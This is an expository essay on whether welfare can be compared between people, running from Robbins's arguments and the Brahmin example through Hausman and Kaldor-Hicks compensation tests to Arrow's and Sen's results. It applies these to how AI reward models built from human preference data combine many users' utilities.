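# Comparing welfare between people in AI reward learning, and capability as an alternative measure

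## What does it mean to compare welfare between people, and why must an AI system do it?

A person's welfare is how well their life goes for them. An interpersonal comparison of welfare is a judgement that one person is better off than another, or that one person gains more from a change than another does. Economists and philosophers have disputed since at least the 1930s whether such judgements can be matters of fact. The dispute now matters to designers of AI systems too, because one system often serves many people and has to favour some of them in ways that leave others worse off.

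Suppose an office assistant can book the only quiet room for either Ann (option X) or Ben (option Y) this morning. Ann gets 1 from X and 0 from Y, while Ben gets 0 from X and 0.6 from Y. The total is 1 for X and 0.6 for Y, so an assistant that adds up the numbers picks X. If Ben's numbers are doubled to 0 and 1.2, he still prefers Y and would make all the same choices as before, but Y now has the larger total, so the assistant picks Y. The assistant switches to Y once Ben's numbers are multiplied by more than 5/3, and it can't tell from Ben's choices alone whether the right factor is above or below 5/3.

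The assistant does not always need a factor. If Ann and Ben both preferred X, no conflict would arise. The assistant could also toss a coin or go by seniority, and neither procedure measures anybody's gain. But a coin toss would give Ben the room half the time, even when Ann has a job interview and Ben wants to read the news, and anyone who objects to that result is already comparing Ann's gain with Ben's. The comparison is therefore necessary only for a system whose designers want it to do the most good in total, and for anyone who wants to judge how much good a cruder rule has done.

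Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the same predicament in assistants built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers normally train these models on conversations with a single user and towards a single score. When several people share an assistant, an action may help some of them and harm others, so the assistant has to combine their utilities. Yang and colleagues have the assistant choose the action with the largest weighted sum of utilities, ∑*wᵢUᵢ*, from those that the rules on authority and privacy allow. Here *Uᵢ* is the utility of user *i*, and *wᵢ* is a weight that someone supplies from outside. In their tests of 26 models, they set the weights themselves. For instance, a chief executive's instruction overrides an engineer's, and everybody counts equally when the assistant schedules a meeting. They leave the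 harder case, in which no such rule settles the weights, to future work.

Giving Ben a weight of 2 has the same effect as doubling his numbers. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how much one person's gain counts against another's. This is true even of equal weights, because the rate then depends on the units each person's numbers are in.

### What a utility number records

A utility function assigns numbers to options to represent one person's preferences. Ordinal utilities show only how the person ranks the options, so 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as 100, 2 and 1. Cardinal utilities also show the relative size of differences, so they can show that the difference between a person's third and second options is twice the difference between the second and first.

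The usual way to get cardinal numbers for a person's preferences is to look at their choices among gambles. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, then some utility function represents those choices, and the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Kopec and Wang, in *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the slides for a 2025 Harvard class, have students try this with four snacks. Their example uses Matt Kopec's own utilities, which are 0.6 for a bar, 0.3 for Snickers, 0.1 for cheese and 0 for jerky. The 0.3 means that Kopec would be as content with Snickers for certain as with a coin toss between the bar and the jerky, because half of 0.6 plus half of 0 is 0.3.

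Doubling all four numbers and adding 5 gives the bar 6.2, Snickers 5.6, cheese 5.2 and jerky 5. Snickers is still exactly halfway between the bar and the jerky, and the new numbers imply all the same choices among lotteries. In general, if *u* represents a person's choices among lotteries, so does *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*, so the choices don't determine the zero or the unit. Kopec and Wang's students have to use numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Once Kopec also gives his least favourite snack 0, only one set of numbers fits his choices, but that uniqueness comes from the two conventions, not from his preferences. If the instructors added a fifth snack that Kopec quite liked, his 0.6 for the bar would have to shrink, even though he would want the bar just as much.

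The zero and unit of a temperature scale are also arbitrary. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both, but we can convert 68°F to 20°C because two thermometers can be placed in the same water. Kopec and Wang contrast this with the case of two voters and argue that no simple conversion links the utility functions of people with different preferences. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made this point in 1957, in a passage quoted by Caradonna and Raines (2026) in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. They wrote that we seem to lack any "outside thing" that both people could measure to find out how their units relate.

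Ann and Ben's assistant lacks a unit comparison, a judgement about how one person's gain or loss compares in size with another's. A level comparison is a judgement about who is better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines both formally. If *Wᵢ(x)* is person *i*'s welfare under option *x*, a level comparison has the form *Wᵢ(x)* ≥ *Wⱼ(y)*, meaning that *i* is at least as well off under *x* as person *j* is under option *y*. A unit comparison gives the ratio of a change in *i*'s welfare to a change in *j*'s as a number.

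Comparisons of welfare levels can change while comparisons of gains and losses stay the same. If we add 10 to both of Ben's original numbers, he has 10 under X and 10.6 under Y. The totals are now 11 and 10.6, so X still wins by 0.4. But Ben is now far better off than Ann under either option, whereas before he was worse off than Ann under X. Adding up welfare to choose between options therefore requires a common unit, but not comparable levels. An assistant told to favour whoever is worse off would need to compare levels. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility allows each person's numbers to be rescaled and shifted separately without losing information. If welfare is measured that way, neither kind of comparison between people is meaningful, though comparisons of differences within one person's life still are.

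So far, utility has meant a record of preference. Whether it also measures welfare is a separate question, and Kopec and Wang warn their students that utility in their sense is neither objective welfare nor happiness. A person can prefer something that does nothing for them or even harms them. In his snack list, for example, Kopec counts it in the bar's favour that it is environmentally friendly, which is a good reason to choose it but has little to do with how well his own morning goes.

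Some of these are harder to compare than others. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, comparisons are harder to justify if welfare is pleasure, which a person can only feel from the inside, than if it consists in satisfied desires or objective goods. With desires, one can at least treat everyone as equally well off when they get what they most want, and equally badly off when they get what they least want. But this counts a person who is content with cheap food, and gets it, as no better off than a person who is satisfied only by caviar, and gets that. According to the entry, it is doubtful that this is fair.

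### How an AI system learns a reward from people

AI developers mostly have records of preference to work with. The standard method of using them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for statisticians. People known as annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. In one of the survey's examples the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. Developers then fit a reward model to many thousands of such choices. It is a learned function that gives each response a score, *r*, and the fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice:

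P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have the same score, the annotator is equally likely to pick either. If one scores 1 point higher, the annotator has a 73 per cent chance of picking it, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88 per cent. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model but keeps the same formula for choices.

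The formula uses only differences in score. Adding 5 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so the zero is as arbitrary here as it is for choices among lotteries. A difference of 1 always gives a 73 per cent chance of choosing the higher-scoring option, but this unit is comparable between annotators only if they choose equally carefully. Liu and colleagues describe versions of the model that allow for variation in care by multiplying the difference in scores by a choice precision, β, which is high for people whose choices follow their utility closely. Someone with a β of 2 and a difference of 1 has the same choice probabilities as someone with a β of 1 and a difference of 2, so we can't tell from choices alone whether a person cares more or chooses more carefully.

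This hardly matters with one annotator, because doubling all of that person's scores would not change which response scores highest, but it matters with many. The basic formula uses a single *r* for everyone, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. If they do and merely make mistakes, more labels bring the estimate closer to the truth. If they want different things, there is no common *r* to estimate, and someone has to choose a target for the reward model. Liu and colleagues list an average utility, the utility of a subgroup, a separate utility for each person and some robust compromise, and they consider choosing among these the central problem, ahead of fitting a richer model. Average utility, the most obvious candidate, is a sum divided by the number of people, so calculating it requires the same exchange rate that the office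 assistant needed.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that standard RLHF largely avoids this decision. They took people's real choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and language-model responses, and fitted a separate utility function to each person. They then calculated how each person would fare under different ways of training one system for everyone. Among 2,387 annotators of language-model responses, some would fare worse under a system trained on pooled comparisons than under one that picks between the two options at random, and the same was true of a system built to maximise the sum of utilities.

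We can tell that some people lose without comparing welfare between people. Whether Ben does worse than he would under a random choice depends only on his own utilities, and doubling them cannot turn a loss into a gain. Evaluating a remedy does require such a comparison. Wojtowicz and colleagues can set a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall, but the tighter they set it, the more the group's mean welfare drops. To judge whether the protection is worth that drop, one has to believe that the mean measures something. This question is especially pressing in the kidney and food data, where participants disagreed mostly about how strongly they preferred things and much less about which things they preferred. The researchers inferred that strength from each person's choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, so a higher value could mean that the person cares more or that they make fewer mistakes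 when choosing.

### "Rarely disputed" or "scientifically impossible"

Kopec and Wang show their students two sentences and ask who is right. Their slides attribute to computer scientists the view that the existence of an interpersonally comparable cardinal utility structure is "rarely disputed", and to economists and most philosophers the view that comparisons of utility between people are "known to be scientifically impossible in economics".

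The slide makes the contrast a little sharper than the originals do. The computer scientists' sentence comes from *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how much total utility a voting rule can lose because it uses only rankings. The original sentence describes cardinal utility as rarely disputed and does not mention comparison between people; Kopec and Wang added the words "interpersonally comparable". The addition is still a fair description of the survey, which goes on to add up utilities across voters. In one of its examples, half of the voters prefer option *a* and half prefer *b*. Those who prefer *a* are nearly indifferent, with utility of about 1/2 for each option, while the others have utility 1 for *b* and 0 for *a*. With *n* voters, *a* totals about *n*/4 and *b* about 3*n*/4, so a rule that picks *a* achieves about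 a third of the total utility that *b* would have given.

Each voter's numbers in this example sum to 1, which is the usual convention in that literature. If every voter were instead given 1 for the preferred option and 0 for the other, no voter's preferences would change, even over lotteries between the two options, but *a* and *b* would tie at *n*/2. The threefold loss is real only if the original convention puts all the voters on one scale, which the economists deny.

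Pierre Lemieux wrote that sentence in a 2022 article on the economics site Econlib. He takes the argument from Lionel Robbins, who made it at the London School of Economics in the 1930s, and illustrates it with a transfer of $50 from a rich woman to a poor man. She would have bought another bottle of Burgundy, and he buys three cases of beer. Does she lose less than he gains? Would the answer change if he bought milk? Lemieux holds that anyone who answers is applying their own values, and that no evidence could settle the questions.

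Not all economists agree with Lemieux. In the comments below his article, Scott Sumner granted that such comparisons are opinions, but added that so were the principles Lemieux wanted to use instead, such as the equality of all individuals. Sumner also thought plenty of evidence showed that an additional dollar matters more to the poor than to the rich. Lemieux replied that comparisons of utility are at most moral opinions, which is a much weaker claim than that they are impossible. His reply is close to what Caradonna and Raines report as the broad consensus in economics, that anyone who compares utilities systematically has to bring in a value judgement from outside. Caradonna and Raines try to do better by constructing a common unit from people's rankings alone, though they don't claim that the resulting numbers capture what anyone feels.

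Besides quotations, Kopec and Wang give students an exercise on the question. Each group votes on a snack that all its members will then receive. Afterwards the group tries to agree on a ranking that compares outcomes across people. For example, they consider whether it is better to be Cade, who is vegan, with the bar or Ash, who is more or less on a keto diet, with the cheese. The students then write their private utility numbers under the ranking to see whether the order matches.

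## What exactly did Robbins deny?

Lionel Robbins knew that people compare one another's welfare all the time, as the Harvard students did when they asked whether Cade or Ash would be better off. He objected to economists who presented such comparisons as findings of their science. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he had in mind a particular argument for redistribution that he thought most English economists regarded as axiomatic.

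The argument begins with the law of diminishing marginal utility: the more a person has of something, the less they value one more unit of it. If this is true of income, an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. Moving a pound from the rich person to the poor one therefore raises total utility, as long as the transfer doesn't reduce production.

Robbins accepted the law but denied that it supports the comparison between rich and poor, because the law is about one person at different incomes and the comparison is about two people. Suppose an extra £100 is worth 10 units to Ann if she earns £1,000 and 4 if she earns £2,000, and that it is worth 30 and 12 units to Ben at the same incomes. The law holds for both. But if Ann earns £1,000 and Ben earns £2,000, taking £100 from Ben and giving it to Ann lowers the total, since Ben loses about 12 units and Ann gains only 10.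 Dividing all of Ben's numbers by three would reverse the result without changing any of his choices.

Economists can explain trade without knowing which numbers are right. Someone who buys a loaf for sixpence prefers the loaf to anything else sixpence would buy, and the baker prefers the sixpence to the loaf. Economists don't need to know whether the buyer gets more satisfaction from the exchange than the baker does.

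Robbins also argued that we can test claims about one person's preferences, but not comparisons of satisfaction between people. If you and I disagree about which of two goods A prefers at certain prices, we can ask A, or offer A both goods and watch. If we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking them won't help, because each may claim to get more. Testing their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction".

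Others had raised this doubt before Robbins. In 1871, the economist Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another (reprinted in Levy and Peart 2016, *The Inscrutability of the Mind*). If the ratio were the same for every kind of feeling, we could never discover it, just as the office assistant could not tell from Ben's choices whether to double his numbers. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, also had doubts, and compared adding up different people's happiness to adding 20 apples to 20 pears (quoted in Binmore 2009, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*).

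### The Brahmin's factor of ten

The most famous illustration of this doubt comes from Robbins. In the *Essay*, a representative of another civilisation claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins told the story more fully in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938, reprinted in 1997), a short reply to the economist Roy Harrod. An Indian official tried to explain Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that they could not possibly be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby.

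The Brahmin could accept everything else in the argument for redistribution, including the law of diminishing marginal utility and the aim of maximising total satisfaction. Suppose that doubling either man's income halves the value to him of an extra rupee. If the two men are equally capable of satisfaction, total satisfaction is greatest when they have the same income. If the Brahmin is right about the factor of ten, total satisfaction is greatest when he has ten times the other man's income. So the case for equality depends on assuming that the two men have equal capacities for satisfaction, which doesn't follow from diminishing marginal utility.

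Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin. He wrote in the *Essay* that we could laugh at him, or tell him that his view leads to civil strife and unjust privilege, but we could not refute him. Nor could we prove our own assumption that people in similar circumstances are equally capable of satisfaction. Robbins meant the story to show that the two sides have no common test, though one of them could still be right.

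### Meaningless, untestable or ethical?

Later writers have drawn much stronger conclusions from this. Within a few lines, a Cato Institute essay says first that there is no scientific way to compare people's preference orderings, then that "it makes no sense" to call one person's preference twice as strong as another's, and finally that comparisons are impossible. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 2002 that Robbins had persuaded the whole economics profession that comparisons are "meaningless".

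There are at least three different claims here about comparing welfare between people. The first is that comparisons are meaningless, so "Adam gains more than Eve" is neither true nor false. The second is that they are untestable, so even if the sentence is true or false, no evidence could show which. The third is that they rest on an ethical convention, so we treat people as equally capable of satisfaction for moral reasons, without having discovered that they are.

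The *Essay* gives little support to the claim that Robbins thought comparisons between people were meaningless. He did write that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people", but the sentences leading up to this are about measurement. He also wrote that the argument for redistribution relies on assumptions that can never be verified, "whether they are true or false", which suggests he thought they had meaning, since a meaningless assumption could be neither. Kenneth Arrow, whose theorem on collective choice appeared in 1951, said that comparing utilities "has no meaning". The two positions are easy to confuse because both writers kept comparisons out of their economics.

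Robbins clearly held that comparisons are untestable, and he used the examples of the blood test and the caste to illustrate this. But he also called comparisons "essentially normative" and, in the preface to the second edition (1935), value judgements. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, notes that Robbins blurred two ideas, since the main text had emphasised convention. The step from "untestable" to "value judgement" isn't valid as it stands. Nobody can now find out how many people were in the Roman Forum on the morning of Caesar's death, but that is still a factual question.

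The two claims fit together better if we separate a proposition from the decision to rely on it. Whether the Brahmin enjoys his income ten times as much may be a factual question that nobody can answer. A finance minister still has to set tax rates, and can't estimate their effect on total satisfaction without assuming something about people's capacities for it. The minister's reasons for assuming that these capacities are equal can't come from evidence, so they have to be moral or practical.

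Robbins's reply to Harrod supports this reading. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes it at length to correct Putnam. Robbins wanted economists to state their conclusion conditionally: *if* people have equal capacity for satisfaction, then a transfer can be said to increase social welfare. He thought the justification for assuming equal capacity was "more ethical than scientific", and he agreed with Harrod that economists should make the assumption and work out what follows. He described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and thought that political calculations that do not treat people as if they were equal are in most cases "morally revolting". He wrote that the practical implications of his disagreement with Harrod were "very slender".

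Robbins distinguished treating people as if they were equally capable of satisfaction from claiming that they are. In a footnote to the *Essay*, he said that being told he was as capable of satisfaction as his neighbour made him indignant, but that he was quite willing to accept that it is convenient to assume so. He also had a separate argument that would hold even if economists discovered a perfect measure of satisfaction. Showing that a policy increased total satisfaction would not show that anyone ought to adopt it, because that conclusion also requires the judgement that society should increase the total.

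Harrod and others found this hard to accept because economists wanted to give advice with the authority of science, a reason that had little to do with measuring satisfaction. Harrod complained that without comparisons the economist as an adviser would be "completely stultified". Robbins replied that economists were free to give moral and political advice, just as botanists may have opinions about the layout of gardens, as long as they didn't present it as science. Scarantino concludes that the two sides were deadlocked by the end of the 1930s, with the critics asking for the authority that Robbins denied they could have.

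### Everyday comparisons and other minds

The claim that comparisons are meaningless is hard to reconcile with how well people understand them. In Richard Jeffrey's *Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1974), two children have to share one can of soup. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to clam chowder. They agree on the chowder. Eve could have believed that Adam minds more and still insisted on tomato soup because Adam chose yesterday. Her belief about who minds more therefore differs from her view about who should get their way, which is an objection to saying, with Lemieux, that the children are only expressing a moral opinion about who should give way.

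List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, explains why a lack of evidence would not make such beliefs meaningless. Evidence underdetermines a claim if it is consistent with both that claim and a rival. The matter is indeterminate only if there is also no fact that makes either one correct. Jevons's thousandfold difference is a case of underdetermination. He wrote that one mind's susceptibility "may, for what we know" be greater, as if there were a fact we don't know. Concluding that there is no such fact requires a further premise, for example that a statement has no meaning unless we can test it.

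List goes further and argues that comparisons can be possible even if there is no such fact. He borrows an argument from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that rival schemes for translating a language could each fit everything its speakers say and do. Translators manage anyway, because long-standing conventions favour one scheme. Similarly, we could choose between rival scales of utility by deciding that certain situations count as equally good for everyone, or by assuming a fixed link between utility and something observable. List thinks neither method is arbitrary, though neither is purely empirical.

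Robbins argued that comparisons are untestable because A cannot measure by introspection what is going on in B's mind. Critics replied that the same argument would stop A from knowing that B has a toothache, which A can't feel but can have excellent evidence for. The economist Ian Little argued similarly in 1950 that we judge how happy other people are from what they say and do, and that such judgements are ordinary factual ones, however rough. Robbins's own test for preferences depends on similar evidence. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, points out that even recording a choice involves an assumption about somebody's mind, because the same movement could be a reflex or sleepwalking.

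This reply works against anyone who thinks we know nothing of other minds, but it doesn't refute the Brahmin, who can agree that the untouchable feels hunger and pleasure and dispute only how much. In 1955, John Harsanyi answered this kind of objection by arguing that if two people are alike in everything we can observe, we have no grounds to suppose they differ in some hidden way. Scientists apply the same principle when they decline to add an undetectable force to a theory that works without it. Harsanyi's argument makes the Brahmin's factor of ten look unscientific, which is more than Robbins thought anyone could show.

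The principle is less helpful when people visibly differ. Suppose Ben groans at a long meeting and Ann sits through it in silence. She may mind less or only complain less, and the principle doesn't settle which to assume. Donald Davidson thought we must already have some common standard, because we can make sense of another person's desires only by relating them to our own. That would explain why comparisons come naturally to us. But two observers who each understood Ann and Ben well could still disagree about how large Ben's discomfort was relative to Ann's.

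Often we don't need an exact ratio. Amartya Sen developed this idea, which he called partial comparability, in 1970, using the burning of Rome as his example. To say that the fire lowered the total welfare of Romans, we only have to rule out the enormous weights that would let Nero's pleasure outweigh everyone else's suffering. In the quiet room case, the assistant only needs to know whether Ben's factor is below 5/3. If we know only that the factor is between 1/2 and 3/2, the assistant should still choose Ann. If the range is 1/2 to 3, either total could be larger.

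Sen's approach weakens the claim that comparisons are untestable, since rough evidence can be enough for a definite answer. But the Brahmin can still reject the range, which rests on the same everyday kind of evidence as the claim that Adam hates tomatoes. Scarantino reports that Lindley Fraser, who reviewed the *Essay* in 1932, accepted such evidence because all social relations involve uncertainty about other people. Harrod agreed that comparisons are vague but thought it slightly ridiculous for economics to be so strict about them when it was full of conjecture anyway. Robbins's standard of proof would also exclude much else that economists wanted to say.

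### Hausman on satisfied preferences

These replies mostly concern feelings. Many economists instead take a person's welfare to be the satisfaction of their preferences. A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whatever they feel about it. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman (1995) asks how we could compare two people's welfare on this theory, and his answer doesn't depend on the difficulty of knowing what other people feel or want.

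Suppose we know exactly how Ira and Jill rank everything they can conceive of. Jill seems better off than Ira if her situation is higher in her ranking than his is in his. We could measure height by counting the options below each situation, but the count depends on how finely we divide the options. If we include lotteries, infinitely many options lie above and below any intermediate one. The count would also depend on what Ira and Jill happen to be able to imagine, which has no moral importance. Rankings alone therefore give only three positions to compare: the top, the bottom and everything in between.

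Cardinal utility helps only if it has an upper and a lower limit. Hausman thinks the only correct method is then the zero-one rule, which gives everyone 1 at the top of their ranking and 0 at the bottom. He derives this rule from the theory itself, though people usually defend it as fair. If Ira and Jill are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfaction, so neither can have less than the other. Anyone who insists that Jill's bottom might be lower than Ira's is using some other idea of welfare.

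So the title of Hausman's article is stronger than its conclusion. Preference satisfaction can be compared between people in principle, but few people would accept the comparisons. If someone can imagine great bliss, the top of their scale is very high, so an ordinary life counts as worse for them than for a person with less imagination. Sevilla describes two people who both have their most preferred option, though one is depressed and the other happy. The zero-one rule must count them as equally well off. Since morality needs comparisons and this theory gives the wrong ones, Hausman concludes that welfare cannot be the satisfaction of preferences.

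Weintraub's critical note, also called *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1996), disputes both the argument for the rule and Hausman's use of it. Weintraub argues that if a theory of welfare must give ethically acceptable comparisons, then other plausible theories fail too. Even if that is right, it does not provide a better way to compare Ira's preferences with Jill's.

Hausman thinks Robbins was right to deny that we can compare levels of ordinal utility, but for the wrong reasons. Even a mind-reader who knew Jill's and Ira's rankings perfectly could not match the middle of one with the middle of the other. An ethical commitment to equality wouldn't help either, because it doesn't tell us which points in the two rankings correspond. For anyone who has only records of preference, this is a harder problem than the one Robbins described, because better access to minds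 would not solve it.

### Policy advice without comparisons

Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, both former members of Robbins's circle at the London School of Economics, looked for a way to recommend policies without comparing people's utility. Under the test Kaldor proposed in 1939, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose cheaper imported grain is worth £50 million to people who buy bread and costs landowners £30 million. The buyers could pay the landowners £30 million and still be £20 million better off, so the change passes. The test measures each person's gain or loss by what they would pay or accept, so nobody has to judge whether a pound means more to a landowner or to a labourer. Kaldor left politicians to decide whether the winners should actually pay the compensation.

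In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change can pass the test and that, once it is made, undoing it can pass too. Suppose Ann has two sandwiches and Ben has one coffee, and a change would leave Ann with one sandwich and Ben with two coffees. Both like having more of either, and both prefer a sandwich with a coffee to two of the same thing.

| | Ann has | Ben has |
|---|---|---|
| Old arrangement | 2 sandwiches | 1 coffee |
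| New arrangement | 1 sandwich | 2 coffees |
| New, if Ben gives Ann a coffee | 1 sandwich, 1 coffee | 1 coffee |
| Old, if Ann gives Ben a sandwich | 1 sandwich | 1 sandwich, 1 coffee |

The move to the new arrangement passes the test. Ben gains from it and could give Ann one of his coffees, which would leave her better off than under the old arrangement and Ben no worse off. But the move back passes too. Ann gains from it and could give Ben a sandwich, which would leave him better off than with two coffees and Ann no worse off than with her single sandwich. Both results follow from applying the test correctly, so we can't use it to decide which arrangement is better.

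Economists amended the test to require that a change pass the original test and its reversal fail it. The amended test avoids the contradiction here only because it doesn't rank the options for Ann and Ben's lunch. Scarantino reports that further limitations emerged until Paul Samuelson showed in 1950 that compensation tests can rank policies only in special cases.

Little raised a different objection in the same year, which applies even when the test gives a single answer. Suppose Ben is rich and would pay £50 for the quiet room so that he can read the news. Ann needs it for a job interview but can afford only £20. Ben could give Ann £30 and still be better off, so the test favours giving him the room. If he pays her, both of them gain and nobody has to compare their welfare. If he doesn't, Ann loses the room, and calling the result an improvement means judging that Ben's gain justifies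 her loss. The test bases that judgement on what each of them would pay, so Ben's interests count for more because he is richer.

Kaldor and Hicks assumed that removing comparisons of utility would free economics of value judgements. In Scarantino's view, they misunderstood Robbins, who saw these comparisons as only one of several value judgements in welfare economics. Robbins wrote in 1959 that the huge literature on compensation left an impression of "effort which is largely wasted".

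### What better data could change

We would learn more about what each person prefers and how they weigh risks if we recorded more of their choices, but no number of recorded choices would reveal Jevons's uniform factor.

Facial expressions, reports of pain and brain scans could provide evidence that choices don't. Suppose a certain pattern of brain activity appears whenever Ann rates a pain at 6 out of 10, and the same pattern appears in Ben when he says 3. Ben may feel the same pain and rate it lower, or the same activity may hurt him less. Sevilla proposes that mental states of a given type correspond to brain states of a given type. If so, Ann and Ben feel the same pain and differ only in how they report it. This correspondence is an assumption of the kind that List describes, a fixed link between something observable and utility. Scans of Ann alone could not establish that it also holds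 for Ben, but the similarity of human brains gives us a reason to accept it, much as Harsanyi's principle does. With that assumption, comparing two pains would be a difficult measurement problem, and Robbins's claim that nobody could ever test such a comparison would be false. Comparing whole lives would still be harder, since Sevilla leaves open whether any single attitude sums up how well a person's life is going.

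Someone who thinks that comparisons are meaningless could accept all of these results and say that they compare only brains, just as Robbins said that a blood test compares only blood. A scan alone can't refute that position, but it would become less attractive if reports, expressions and brain activity kept pointing to the same person as suffering more, and if treatments chosen on that basis kept relieving the people we expected them to relieve.

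The ethical question would remain even with a perfect instrument. Suppose the scans showed that the Brahmin really did get ten times as much satisfaction from every rupee. Robbins could no longer say that equality was a convenient assumption about something nobody can know. He would have to decide whether to treat the two men as equals anyway, knowing that this would reduce total satisfaction.

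## Which comparisons does each way of combining interests need?

After Robbins, economists had each person's ranking of the options but no way to compare welfare between people. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that would use only these rankings, whatever they were, to produce a single ranking for the group. He proved that no acceptable rule exists when there are three or more options.

Voting theorists had known since the eighteenth century that majority rule can fail at this. Suppose Ann ranks Indian first, then Thai, then pizza. Ben ranks Thai first, then pizza, then Indian, and Cara ranks pizza first, then Indian, then Thai. Two of the three prefer Indian to Thai, two prefer Thai to pizza, and two prefer pizza to Indian. The majority's preferences go in a circle, so they don't yield a ranking.

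Arrow's theorem is that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all four conditions set out by Roberts (2006) in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. The rule must produce a consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings are. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must agree (the Pareto condition). The group's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two (independence). There must also be no dictator, a person whose preferences become the group's whatever everybody else wants.

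Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, apply the theorem to developers who train AI systems on many people's judgements of possible responses. Developers who want to work from rankings and avoid a dictator have to relax independence. Many voting methods then become available, but they can pick different winners. In one of the paper's examples, 23 voters rank options A, B and C. C wins under the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. A wins under instant runoff, which drops the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. B wins under ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority when the majorities form a circle. None of these methods takes into account how much voters care about the result.

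Amartya Sen traced the problem to the information that Arrow allowed. Sen (1999) explains in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that Arrow had ruled out comparisons between people, leaving roughly the information a ballot records. That is enough for electing a committee but not for dividing goods. If three selfish people vote on how to divide a cake, any two can outvote the third and share the third person's slice. The loser can then offer one of the winners a better deal, so majority rule never settles on a division. The votes would also be the same whether the loser was starving or had just eaten. Sen showed that Arrow's conditions become compatible once a rule can use comparisons between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information of this kind the most promising way around the theorem.

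In 1970 Sen proved that Arrow's conclusion still holds if people's utilities are cardinal but not comparable, so it isn't enough to know how strongly each person prefers one option to another by that person's own standards. As Roberts explains, cardinal utility shows how one difference in a person's life compares in size with another, which takes at least three options. Independence requires a rule to rank X and Y using only people's numbers for those two options. Ben's numbers for the quiet room are 0 and 0.6, but his zero and unit are arbitrary, so 0 and 600 would represent his preferences equally well. The rule can therefore use only the order of his two numbers, which is the same information as a ranking.

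### Which rules survive rescaling

Sen's general method is to identify which changes to people's welfare numbers preserve the meaningful information. If only each person's ranking of the options is meaningful, we may replace their numbers with any others in the same order. If units are comparable between people but levels are not, we may add a different constant to each person's numbers, but we may multiply them only by a positive factor that is the same for everyone. A rule for combining the numbers is admissible only if no permitted change alters how it ranks the options.

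In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers worked out which rules pass this test and meet Arrow's other conditions when units are comparable. Roberts extended the results to other kinds of comparison in 1980. The table gives the main results for rules that treat people alike where possible. Its last two columns apply the rules to the quiet room example. In the original numbers, Ann has 1 if she gets the room (X) and 0 if Ben does (Y), while Ben has 0 under X and 0.6 under Y. The second version adds 1 to Ann's welfare in both cases, so she has 2 under X and 1 under Y.

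| What we can compare | Permitted changes | Rules that remain | Original numbers | Ann better off by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | Any change that keeps each person's order | Dictatorship | The dictator's choice | The dictator's choice |
| Differences within one life | A separate zero and unit for each person | Dictatorship | The dictator's choice | The dictator's choice |
| Levels | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Maximin, leximin | Maximin ties, leximin picks X | Y |
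| Units | A separate zero for each person, one shared unit | The utilitarian sum | X | X |
| Levels and units | One shared zero and unit | The sum, maximin, leximin and mixtures | X, or a tie under maximin | X or Y, depending on the mixture |

Maximin, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, picks the option that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. In the original numbers, the worst-off person has 0 under both options, so X and Y tie. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person, who has 1 under X and 0.6 under Y, so it picks X. In the second version, Ben is worst off under both options but better off under Y, so both rules pick Y, which gives him the room.

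The two versions differ only by a constant added to Ann's numbers. If levels aren't comparable, this change means nothing, so maximin fails the test because its result changes from a tie to a win for Y. The sum passes because X still leads by 0.4.

The sum fails if levels are comparable but units are not. In the second version, X has a total of 2 and Y has 1.6. Taking the square root of all four numbers keeps them in the same order but changes the totals to about 1.41 for X and 1.77 for Y. The sum now favors Y instead of X, while maximin favors Y both before and after.

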